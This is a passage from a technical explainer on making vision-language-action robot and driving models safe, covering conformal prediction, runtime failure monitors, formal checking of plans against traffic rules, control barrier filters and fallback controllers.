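Engineers could measure the gap by collecting real photographs and checking whether the generator can reproduce each one closely enough. If it reproduces all of 3,000 randomly chosen photographs, then by the zero-failure bound, up to one real image in 1,000 could still fall outside the proof. That is no better than the bound from 3,000 test turns without a failure. However, engineers must repeat the test turns whenever they retrain the driving model, while they can reuse the photographs and the generator and have the verifier redo the proof.

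### Assuming a limit on perception errors

Engineers can also leave the images out of the proof by assuming a limit on how wrong the perception system can be. In the braking example, the vehicle needed 9.3 metres to stop and had 10. Simple arithmetic proves that it stops before the crossing, provided the camera system overestimates the distance by no more than 0.7 metres.

This kind of proof can handle long sequences of decisions because it contains no large network. However, it assumes how the model behaves, and engineers have to justify that assumption. For a laser scanner, they can use the physics of the device and the manufacturer's measurements, but for a VLM that estimates distances from images, they have only tests, so the zero-failure bound applies again. Errors may also persist from one image to the next, because a dark coat that causes an error in one frame will probably cause errors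 in the following frames.

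## Can the system tell when the model is likely to be wrong?

With warning, a vehicle could cope with many of its model's mistakes by slowing down, taking another picture or handing control to a person. The easiest warning to obtain would be low confidence from the model itself.

### What a model's confidence measures

When OpenVLA chooses a movement, it computes a probability for each of seven tokens. Training adjusted these probabilities to match what human demonstrators did next in similar scenes, so they measure how predictable the next movement is, not how likely the robot is to finish its task. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the model may give each route a probability of 0.5, even though both would succeed. If the arm has learned to reach for the place where a can of soup used to be, the model may give that movement a probability near 1, even though the arm will miss.

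A confidence $C$ is calibrated if, among all the runs in which it has the value $c$, a share $c$ succeed:

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid C = c) = c$$

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tests whether the confidence of four VLAs that output tokens matches how often they succeed. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and compared the result with the outcomes of 500 simulated runs for each group of LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a run, then levelled off or got worse again. After a robot knocks over a wine bottle, its chance of success may be close to zero, but the model can still give its next movement a high probability. Averaging the confidence over the whole run so far separated successes from failures better. But near the end of the runs, even those with the lowest confidence had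 a high average confidence, and almost all of them failed.

Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. Engineers can also fit a curve that converts reported confidence into observed success rates. Both methods bring confidence closer to the actual success rate on average, but neither limits how large the error can be. *VLAConf* (2026) instead estimates the chance of success from the model's internal features, so it also works for models such as π0 that have no token probabilities.

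### A threshold from 99 examples

Conformal prediction does give a limit that holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. In split conformal prediction, the simplest form, engineers set aside some labelled examples that the model was not trained on.

Suppose a planner has to choose between "stop", "turn left" and "go straight", and the engineers have 99 junction scenes for which they know the right choice. For each scene they compute a score,

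$$s_i = 1 - p(\text{right answer}_i)$$

which is high when the model gave the right answer little probability. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold $q$. For a new scene, they keep every answer whose probability is at least $1 - q$.

The new scene also has a score, which nobody can compute because the right answer is unknown. But if the scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case it is no higher than $q$, so the right answer is in the set. In general, for $n$ examples and an error level $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, and

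$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil, \qquad \Pr\big(\text{right answer} \in \text{set}\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

With $n = 99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, $k$ is 90. Suppose $q$ is 0.7 and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.55, "turn left" 0.35 and "go straight" 0.10. The set contains "stop" and "turn left", since both have a probability of at least $1 - q = 0.3$. The vehicle then has to ask someone or take the more cautious option. A worse model would produce higher scores and a higher threshold, so its sets would be larger. In the extreme, every set would contain every answer, so it would always include the correct one but wouldn't help the vehicle choose.

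The argument assumes only that all orderings of the 100 scenes are equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption fails if the 99 scenes come from dry days and the new one has snow. It also fails if the 99 scenes are consecutive video frames from a single drive, because they all show the same situation.

The 90% coverage rate is an average over situations like those in the calibration set, so it is not guaranteed at any particular junction. If one junction in ten has a pedestrian on the crossing, the prediction set could omit the right answer at every one of those junctions and the guarantee would still hold. The rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples in each, the true rate varies between sets around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

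### Twenty decisions in a row

A robot makes many decisions in one task, and an error in any of them may spoil it. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and the engineers want all 20 sets to contain the right answer in 90% of tasks. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so it is enough to allow each decision an error of

$$\frac{0.1}{20} = 0.005$$

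or 0.5%. If errors were independent, the engineers could allow 0.53%, which is hardly different. The bound is more wasteful when errors tend to occur together.

For an error level of 0.5%, $k$ must be at least 99.5% of $n + 1$ but cannot exceed $n$, so the engineers need at least 199 examples. With exactly 199, the threshold is the largest score, and one odd example can raise it so high that the sets include almost everything. A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so the same calculation would require at least 359,999 examples for 90% reliability over that hour.

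### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models. Its method, KnowNo, turns planning into a multiple-choice question. The language model receives a written description of the scene and the instruction, proposes four possible next steps, and assigns a probability to each and to a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Conformal prediction then selects a set of options. If the set contains only one, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose. For example, if someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl beside a plastic one, the set should contain an option for each bowl.

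Ren and colleagues avoided the union bound by calibrating on whole tasks. They scored each task by the lowest probability that the right answer received at any step. If that probability clears the threshold, the right answer is in the set at every step, so 99 labelled tasks are enough for 90% reliability however many steps each one has. Labelling 400 multi-step tasks took them about four hours, though, compared with an hour and a half for single-step tasks. They also allowed for an unlucky calibration set, since being 99% sure of an 85% success rate with 400 examples requires calibrating for roughly 89%.

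In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot chose correctly throughout in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Without help, it completed the task in 38% of trials.

In a second experiment, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen with a target of 85%. Its choices were right in 87% of trials, but it completed only 76% of the tasks because the gripper sometimes dropped things, which the guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is accurate and that the person answers correctly. The robot asked for help in 67% of these trials, and the guarantee gives no separate reliability figure for the other 33%. If all the permitted errors fell there, the robot would be wrong in 15 of every 33 tasks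 it did alone, or 45%.

Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options regardless of their content. The share of correct choices still reached 87%, but the robot would have asked for help 86% of the time, and at a junction nobody may be available to answer.

### Separate scores for perception and planning

KnowNo assumes the scene description is correct. Bhatt and colleagues used a VLM and scored its perception and its plan separately, so that engineers could tell which had caused a problem. If the picture is unclear, the system needs another one, but if the model plans badly from a clear picture, it needs more training.

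For perception, they calibrated the vision encoder's object labels on 3,000 objects in 542 images from the Carla driving simulator. If a new image scored below 0.7, the robot turned its camera, switched to another camera, or waited and tried again. For planning, they collected the VLM's plans and its confidence in them for 400 simulated images, then used software to check each plan against the ten driving rules. At run time, the vehicle carried out only plans that scored at least 0.7. They also fine-tuned the VLM on plans that passed the check, leaving out images with low perception scores.

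On 50 real driving scenes, looking again raised the average perception score from 0.842 to 0.936. The average probability that a plan followed the rules rose from 32% to 96% after fine-tuning, compared with 93% for a similar method that did not filter the images. Four of the 50 final plans broke a rule. All four scored below 0.7, so rejecting plans below that threshold cut violations from 8% to zero. With at most 46 plans accepted, however, the true violation rate could still be as high as 6% by the zero-failure bound. Bhatt and colleagues do not report how many good plans the threshold rejected.

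They describe both scores as lower bounds on a probability of being right, but the derivations do not support this. For perception, the difficulty is the order of the steps. Conformal prediction requires the error level before the new image arrives. Bhatt and colleagues instead look at the new image's confidences, choose the threshold that leaves only the top label in the set, and read off the matching error level from the calibration scores:

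$$u_p = \Pr\big(s \le 1 - p_{\text{second}}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{second}}$ is the confidence of the second-ranked label for the new image. The result is the share of calibration objects whose correct label received at least that much confidence.

That share can be far from the chance that the top label is right. For example, a model might label each object "pedestrian" or "shadow", with confidence that varies evenly between 0.5 and 1, and be right 60% of the time at every confidence level. Of 100 calibration objects, the 60 it labels correctly have scores below 0.5, and the 40 it labels wrongly have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The model then gives a new object 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "shadow". The threshold is 0.9, and 92 of the 100 calibration scores are below it, so the formula gives 92% for a label that has a 60% chance of being right.

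For planning, the difficulty is the choice of examples. Bhatt and colleagues calibrated only on plans that had passed the rule check. A conformal threshold from such plans controls

$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{plan is good}) \quad \text{rather than} \quad \Pr(\text{plan is good} \mid \text{accept})$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 plans are good and the threshold accepts 90% of the good ones, or 810. If bad plans get equally high confidence, it also accepts 90 of the 100 bad ones, and a tenth of the accepted plans are bad, the same share as without the threshold. If it accepts only five bad plans, the share is 0.6%. The calibration data would be the same in both cases because it contains no bad plans.

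The formula for the planning score gives a new plan with a confidence of 0.8 the share of good calibration plans whose confidence was at least 0.2, which is neither of the two probabilities above. The score may still rank plans usefully, as the four rejected plans suggest. To turn this ranking into a safety claim, engineers could fix the threshold in advance, apply it to new labelled scenes and count how many accepted plans break a rule.

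### Watching the robot at work

A VLA doesn't output a plan that software could check, so researchers have built separate runtime monitors. These compute a failure score throughout a run and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. *SAFE* (2025) compares several signals on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%.

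| Signal | Familiar tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of any chosen token | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Disagreement among 10 sampled movements | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Distance from features of past successes and failures | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| SAFE, a small network trained on internal features | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The token figures are averages over two of the four test settings, because the other two used models without action tokens. They are still low enough to confirm that a model's own confidence is a weak predictor of its errors.

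Checking for disagreement between samples works better but takes longer. Sampling ten movements instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond. Agreement is also weak evidence that a movement is right. Samples from one model share its biases, so all ten may send the arm to where the soup used to be. Ren and colleagues found the same problem when they gave a language model each question with 20 different prompts. In some scenes, none of the 20 produced the right option. Disagreement between separate models can be more informative, but Choi and colleagues measured failures that models share, which limits what can be concluded when they agree. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a check on consecutive movements with one on internal features, and it describes failures in which both looked normal for so long that the alarm came late or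 never.

Measuring how unusual an input is can be a poor way to predict failure, because a general-purpose robot often meets new objects and instructions, and many of these runs succeed. Two learned detectors of unusual inputs each scored about nine percentage points lower on new tasks than on familiar ones.

Engineers can also ask a second model to judge the scene. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on written descriptions of what a walking robot had encountered in a room under construction. o4-mini flagged all the dangerous descriptions but also 30% of the safe ones. GPT-4o flagged 89% of the dangerous descriptions and 60% of the safe ones. On invented descriptions of road scenes, GPT-4o flagged all the dangerous scenes but also 77% of the safe ones. These models are old by 2026 standards,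 but delay remains a problem for any large model that has to judge a scene before the vehicle reaches a crossing.

Ganai and colleagues therefore did the slow work in advance, having a large model list ten kinds of danger, such as "near human". During operation, a fast text-matching model checked whether the current description was closer to one of these dangers than nearly all known safe descriptions were. The best version caught 82% of the dangers in the construction room with 2% false alarms. But the text-matching model that did best there came third on invented boat scenes, so someone choosing a model before the test could have gotten much worse results.

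### Is the alarm early enough?

An alarm can help prevent a collision only if it comes beforehand. Published figures on warning time are hard to compare because *Progress Probes P²* (2026) measures the share of the run that has passed when the alarm is raised, while *FailureSpot* (2026) reports alarms before the average moment of failure. Neither figure shows that a particular alarm came before the failure it was meant to predict.

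Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, checked run by run whether a monitor could catch failures in time. They had Gemini mark the moment in each video when the mistake became apparent, and trained a small network only on what came before it. They measured the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. For π0.5, this was 75% on familiar LIBERO tasks and 48% on new ones. In tests on a real robot, it was 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, barely above the 25% for a version of SAFE. On average across those false-alarm rates, the monitor missed most failures on new tasks or caught them too late.

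Whether an alarm comes early enough also depends on what the robot can do in response. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator by saving its complete state throughout each run and restarting the robot from every saved point. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 runs under altered conditions. Carrying on from a saved point would probably have succeeded in only 14 of them. When the robot could also pause, let go and back away before continuing, the number rose to 34. In the runs where backing away could help, the last point at which it was useful typically came around step 64 of 220. A simple monitor for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but on average at step 133.

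Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of scoring monitors. All their failed runs lasted until the time limit, so a monitor that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly. When they evaluated the progress monitor on the early part of each run, its score fell from 98% to 64%.

### When failures are rare

Suppose a vehicle fails in one run in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 95. There are also 99,900 successful runs, and 5% of them, or 4,995, set off the alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

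$$\frac{\pi\,d}{\pi\,d + (1-\pi)\,f} = \frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

where $\pi$ is the failure rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. About 53 in every 54 alarms are false. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

The share of alarms that are real is much higher in experiments because robots fail more often there. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58 to 71% of their monitor's alarms are real, at false-alarm targets of 10 to 50%. This implies that roughly two fifths of the runs, or more, were failures. With one failure in 1,000 runs and a false-alarm rate of 10%, no more than about 1% of alarms would be real, even if the monitor caught every failure.

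False alarms also waste time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that each restart wastes ten times the length of a normal run. OpenVLA-OFT failed 13.7% of its runs. Stopping a failing run immediately would save about 0.23 restarts' worth of time, while interrupting a good run would waste about 1.24, since the robot has to begin again. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would therefore waste more time than it saved once its false-alarm rate passed about 3%. The progress monitor's rate was 7.25%. This calculation counts only time, so it suits a packing robot. If a failure could injure someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable, though a car that keeps stopping in traffic for no reason is also a hazard.

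The monitor also misses 5% of failures. In the example, it reduces the rate of failures without warning from one in 1,000 to one in 20,000, which is still 500 times the target of one in ten million for the left turn. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of failures, engineers would need to test it on 59 failures without a single miss. At one failure per 1,000 runs, that takes about 59,000 runs. They could collect failures faster by searching for them, but those failures may be easier or harder to detect than the ones that occur on the road.

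### When conditions change

A monitor matters most in situations nobody prepared for, which is also where exchangeability fails. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a monitor similar to SAFE to a 5% false-alarm rate on validation runs. On new runs, its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5%.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested two conformal methods on tasks not used in training or calibration. Whichever target was set, the false-alarm rate stayed within it in at most 21% of 14 experiments. Their own method checks each possible threshold against two requirements, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. It gives no threshold if none meets both requirements on the calibration data with enough confidence. When it did give one, the false-alarm rate stayed within the target on new tasks in 40 to 86% of experiments.

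Part of that advantage may come from the four to seven experiments, out of 14, in which the method gave no threshold. These were probably among the harder ones, and the conformal methods had to give a threshold in all 14. On familiar tasks, the reported conformal method met its target in 57 to 71% of experiments. This does not violate its guarantee, which covers only the average over calibration sets. Still, getting no threshold before the robot starts work is more useful to an engineer than getting one that does not hold.

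Bhatt and colleagues calibrated in a simulator and drove in the real world, so they needed evidence that the two were alike. They compared the confidence scores of correct predictions on simulated and real images, found that the two distributions nearly matched, and concluded that the images were identically distributed. But very different images can produce the same distribution of confidence scores. The comparison also excluded incorrect predictions, which would be expected to increase if conditions changed.

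Statisticians have two main corrections for such changes. One gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the conditions of use. Suppose only one of the 99 junction scenes has snow, but half of the owner's trips are in snow. The snowy scene then needs as much weight as the 98 dry ones together. For a new snowy scene, the standard weighted method with a 10% error level returns every possible answer, because one snowy example is too few to support a narrower set. The method also requires knowing how much more common each kind of scene is in use than in the calibration data.

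The other correction adjusts the working error level $\epsilon_t$ after every decision:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \gamma\,(\epsilon - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step such as 0.01. After a miss, the working level falls and the sets grow. In the long run the share of misses approaches $\epsilon$, even if conditions keep changing. However, the method adjusts only after misses occur, and the system must receive feedback about each one. A packing robot can get that feedback when a customer reports a missing item. A vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian but happens to pass her safely may get no signal of the error.

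## Can the model's outputs be made safe from outside?

An alarm reduces risk only if it leads to a safer action. Engineers can put a simpler component between the model and the motors and let it reject or change whatever the model produces. They then need a proof about the simpler component instead of the model. In the left-turn example, the vehicle would stay off an occupied crossing whatever the model produced, provided that the simpler component has information about the pedestrian and a safe command to substitute.

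### Checking a plan against traffic rules

A written plan is the easiest output to check, because it exists before the vehicle moves. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), Yang, Bhatt and colleagues automated this check for driving plans from the language model Llama 2. Their software turns each plan into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, with a condition and an action on each arrow. It then combines the plan's automaton with a second one that describes what can happen at the junction. A program called a model checker examines every possible sequence of events in the combined automaton.

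Take an invented plan for the left turn with three steps: stop, check that the crossing is empty, turn left. The rule is that the vehicle must never enter the crossing while a pedestrian is present, or

$$\Box(\text{pedestrian} \to \neg\,\text{turn left})$$

The junction has two states, with and without a pedestrian, and can switch between them at any step. The combination therefore has 2 × 3 = 6 states, and one possible sequence is

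$$(\text{empty, stop}) \to (\text{empty, check}) \to (\text{pedestrian, turn left})$$

A driving plan that checks the crossing and then turns fails, because a pedestrian can step out between the check and the turn. It passes if it allows the turn only when the crossing is empty, because no sequence of events can then break the rule against turning while someone is crossing.

Yang and colleagues found the same kind of fault in one of Llama 2's plans for a right turn. The plan told the vehicle to look for cars from the left, check for pedestrians, and then turn. Model checking showed that the light could turn red and a car could arrive just after the pedestrian check, and the plan did not tell the vehicle to look again. They argue that a human reviewer would be unlikely to notice this. An earlier version of the method, in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language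 Models* (2022), caught a simpler mistake in which a plan for crossing a road left out walking up to the crossing.

The checks also provided training data. Yang and colleagues collected pairs of plans for the same task and trained Llama 2 to prefer the plan that satisfied more of their 15 traffic rules. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% to over 90%.

However, a plan can satisfy all 15 rules and still be dangerous. Before this training, Llama 2's plan for a left turn at a traffic light was to wait for the green arrow, then wait for oncoming traffic to clear, then turn. It broke the rule against turning without a green arrow while other cars are near, probably because the arrow could change while the vehicle waited for traffic. After training, the plan was to stop if the arrow is not green and turn if it is. This plan passed every rule, although it no longer mentions oncoming traffic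 and never mentions pedestrians. None of the 15 rules forbids turning left while a pedestrian is on the crossing. The closest is $\Box(\text{pedestrian} \to \Diamond\,\text{stop})$, which requires the vehicle to stop eventually if there is a pedestrian, but allows it to drive over the crossing first.

Another rule forbids a left turn when a car is coming from the left. The new plan doesn't check for cars, so it can pass verification only if the junction automaton never has a car coming from the left while the arrow is green. On a real road, a driver may run a red light. Yang and colleagues prove that a verified plan will obey the rules in operation if the junction automaton includes every change that can happen there, and they acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold otherwise.

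### From words to an automaton

Translating the plan can introduce new errors. In Yang and colleagues' method, the language model rewrites its plan using a fixed list of conditions and actions. The right-turn plan ended with an instruction to turn if it was safe, which was rewritten as an instruction to turn if there is no pedestrian on the right. A careful driver would also look for cyclists, but the list has no entry for them. The paper's sample code for the right turn before training departs further from the plan. It checks for a car from the right rather than the left and does not check for pedestrians.

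Such errors do less harm if the vehicle follows the automaton, because the proof then covers what the vehicle does, even if that differs from the written plan. If a VLA or another controller receives the original text instead, the model checker has verified a different plan from the one in use.

An automaton also leaves out time and distance. "Turn left" is a single step, so the rule applies only when the turn begins, but a real turn lasts several seconds and a pedestrian can step out halfway through. The check also assumes that every action succeeds. Engineers could divide the turn into shorter steps and add conditions for speed and distance, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that the computation needed for checking grows exponentially with the number of conditions in the rules. They therefore checked plans only in advance and relied on the calibrated confidence score during driving.

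The automaton also needs input about conditions such as whether a pedestrian is present. *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024) used a vision model to score how well each condition matched the camera image. A score above 0.45 counted as true, a score below 0.2 as false, and anything in between as uncertain. The controller took no action when a condition was uncertain. In a road-crossing test, the vision model mistook a red light for a green one, but its score of 0.4 was in the uncertain range, so the controller waited.

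On a set of driving images, 98.3% of the "true" judgments and 97.5% of the "false" ones were correct. If a run requires $N$ judgments that are not uncertain, Yang, Neary and Topcu put the probability of obeying the rule throughout at

$$P \ge 0.975^N$$

That is 88% for the five judgments in their example and 8% for 100 judgments. A vehicle that made ten judgments a second would reach 100 in ten seconds.

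The score is zero if the vision model doesn't detect the object. Missing a green light is harmless, because the controller waits until the model detects one. But if the model misses a pedestrian, "pedestrian" counts as false rather than uncertain, and the vehicle drives on.

### Limiting a command

A VLA's movements contain no text to check, so engineers filter the commands themselves. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, a number that is zero or more when the state $x$ is safe and negative when it is not. The filter requires

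$$\dot h(x) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a gain that engineers choose. The robot may use up its safety margin, but it must do so more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. If the VLA's command $u_{\text{VLA}}$ meets this condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter makes the smallest correction that does:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

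Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a stationary obstacle 5 metres away and must stay at least 1 metre from it. Then $h = 5 - 1 = 4$, and $h$ falls at the robot's speed $v$. With a gain of 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

$$v \le 0.5 \times (5 - 1) = 2 \text{ metres a second}$$

If the VLA commands a speed of 3 metres a second, the filter reduces it to 2. The limit falls to 1 metre a second at a distance of 3 metres and to zero at 1 metre, so the robot never crosses the line.

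If the perception system reports that the obstacle is 9 metres away, the limit becomes 0.5 × (9 − 1) = 4 metres a second, and the dangerous command of 3 metres a second passes unchanged. If the system keeps overestimating the distance by 4 metres, the filter will still allow 1.5 metres a second at the moment of impact. The filter fails even though its mathematics is correct, because it relies on a wrong distance.

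Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from the reported distance. Allowing for a 4-metre error brings the limit back to 0.5 × (9 − 4 − 1) = 2. But when the system correctly reports 5 metres, the limit becomes zero, so the robot stops 4 metres earlier than it needs to. As in the braking proof, the engineers have to justify the maximum error they assume.

The filter must also account for the obstacle's movement and the robot's braking ability. If the obstacle is a pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second, the speed limit at 5 metres drops from 2 metres a second to 1. With the gain of 0.5, a robot travelling at 2 metres a second can follow the falling limit by braking gently, at no more than 1 metre per second squared. With a gain of 5, the limit at 5 metres would be 20 metres a second, and the robot would have to brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten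 times the acceleration of gravity.

Reachability analysis accounts for such limits by computing the states from which a robot can still avoid harm, even under the worst disturbance the engineers allow for. The car in the earlier braking example needed 6 metres to stop from 8.3 metres a second. If it is still moving at that speed 5 metres from an occupied crossing, the analysis already counts its state as unsafe, because braking can no longer keep it out of the crossing.

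Ganai and colleagues note that both methods need a precise model of the environment and an explicit definition of failure. Standard reachability also takes a lot of computation because it divides the range of every quantity to form a grid. With 100 divisions per quantity, a grid for distance and speed has 10,000 points. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 quantities, a position and a speed for each joint, so its grid has $100^{14}$, or $10^{28}$, points.

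### Filters on robot arms

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, AEGIS, as the first to add control barrier functions to a VLA. A VLM identifies the one object most likely to get in the way, a detector finds it in the image, and depth measurements give its position. The software encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another, and a filter based on the barrier functions keeps the ellipsoids apart.

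Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 in 1,600 simulated runs on SafeLIBERO, their benchmark of LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. They report that the filter improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. The project page for *VLSA* gives a collision avoidance rate of 77.85%, which would mean that more than a fifth of runs still had a collision. That rate may come from an earlier version of the experiments.

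Collisions can happen despite the proof because the theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. It does not cover the rest of the arm, so an elbow can still hit something, and AEGIS models only one obstacle at a time. To remove stray readings, the software also discards the 20% of measured points furthest from the obstacle's centre, which may include the end of the handle if the obstacle is a pan. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses two of the remaining problems, protecting the rest of the arm and avoiding moving hazards.

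Perception errors also lower task success. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters given the obstacles' true positions with filters that relied on images and language. Both kinds reduced collisions, but robots whose filters had the true positions completed more tasks and had about as many collisions or fewer. Results from simulators that supply those positions are therefore likely to be optimistic. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) compares its own method with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, taking obstacle positions from the simulator to test control separately from perception.

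AEGIS raised task success, probably because obstacles had made some of the unfiltered runs fail. But a filter can also make a robot stall. Suppose an obstacle is directly between the gripper and its target, and the VLA commands the arm to move straight ahead. At the edge of the safety margin, the safe command closest to the VLA's is to stay still. The next image looks almost the same, so a VLA without memory repeats its command and the arm stays where it is.

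*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports tests of three filters in a task where a robot could spill the contents of a bag. All three prevented spills. Two, including one that switches to a backup instead of making small corrections, also caused more stalled runs. The third raised task success. Nobody has a simple formula for when a bag will spill, so the filters rely on a trained network to predict it. Engineers who use such a filter need evidence about that network as well as about the robot's main model.

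Manipulation adds a conflict that driving mostly lacks, because the robot has to touch its target. *ProbeAct* (2026) uses a filter based on barrier functions to keep an arm away from places where it has already failed. Permanently blocking off an area after every minor error would restrict the robot enough to lower its success rate, so the program at first pushes the arm back and lets it try again. It switches the filter off while the arm grasps and carries an object. That is reasonable for a system meant to recover from failed grasps, but a filter meant to protect people would have to keep working while the robot carried a knife or a cup of hot coffee.

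### Handing control to a simpler controller

Engineers can also take control away from the model instead of correcting its commands. In the Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches between it and a simple, verified backup. At the junction, a VLA could drive, with a backup controller that can only brake.

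The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the car is moving at 8.3 metres a second, the backup needs 6 metres to stop it, and the module checks every 0.1 seconds. The car covers 0.83 metres between checks, so the module must switch if the car is within 6.83 metres of an occupied crossing and still moving at that speed. The module needs data on the car's distance from the crossing and whether anyone is on it, but not on how the VLA reached its decision. A module that waits for a runtime monitor's alarm may switch too late.

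Braking is also not always safe. A car that stops on a railway line is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a drone that switches off its motors will fall. Ganai and colleagues' system, FORTRESS, therefore looks for a suitable fallback in the scene. For a drone, the operators describe places to land, such as empty flat roofs, and a VLM marks matching points in the camera image. Each query takes about 5.8 seconds, so the system runs them during normal flight and stores the answers.

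When a monitor raises an alarm, a planner looks for a path $\tau$ to one of the stored places that keeps the worst danger along the way as low as possible:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau\, \max_h\, \max_{x \in \tau}\, \theta_h(x)$$

Here $\theta_h(x)$ is positive if hazard $h$, such as a fire or a physical obstacle, makes position $x$ unsafe. A path is acceptable only if the maximum is zero or less. If no path is acceptable, the planner tries another landing place.

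In a simulated city, FORTRESS found safe paths more often than two earlier methods that Ganai and colleagues adapted for the comparison. The VLM sometimes marked landing places close to people or cars, so the safety check on each path was necessary. On the drone's small onboard computer, checking for hazards took about 0.01 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds. A car at 8.3 metres a second would travel nearly 11 metres in that time, more than the 10 metres it has before the crossing. A faster computer would help, but the car would still need a backup that simply brakes for sudden dangers.

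Ganai and colleagues assume that each hazard stays in place and has a fixed radius. They leave moving goals, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, to future work. They also give no plan for when every stored place is unsafe to reach.

### Guardrails outside the model or safety inside it

Some hazards depend on what an object or action means. A filter can keep a robot's arm from hitting someone, but Kim and colleagues point out that it cannot infer that handing over a knife may be dangerous. A language model may recognise that danger but respond too slowly to prevent a collision. Researchers often test collision avoidance and hazard recognition separately. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) evaluates eight VLAs on physical safety, including movement around hands that hold objects, and two other models on reasoning about what is safe to do.

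Kim and colleagues conclude that robots need several safety components outside the model. Monitors would assess the model's perception, plans and commands. A "decision gate" would reject unsuitable plans or ask the user what they meant, and an "action gate" would filter every command before it reached the motors. These components should not share weights or training objectives with the model they guard. Engineers could then test, replace and update each one without retraining the model.

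Kim and colleagues' main example is a household robot that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its gripper. They propose that the monitors instead respond to the danger by setting a keep-out zone of 1 metre around the child, rather than the 0.3 metres that would prevent a collision. The action gate would slow the robot and steer it to a counter further away. If the action gate could not maintain the distance, the decision gate would intervene.

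This imagined case is a good argument that neither a collision filter nor a language model is enough alone, but it doesn't show that combining them would work. The monitors still have to recognise the child and the hot pan, which probably takes another foundation model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may share training data with the one it checks and fail in the same situations. It may also be slow, so they suggest that the action gate make cautious adjustments until it responds.

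Some recent filters trade independence from the model for speed or simplicity. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides its filter with the VLA's own attention weights. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* also uses attention to find which parts of the image led to a movement, which avoids running a separate VLM. It runs its more compute-intensive checks only when a lightweight monitor detects a problem. But if the VLA misses a pedestrian, a filter that relies on its attention may miss the pedestrian too.

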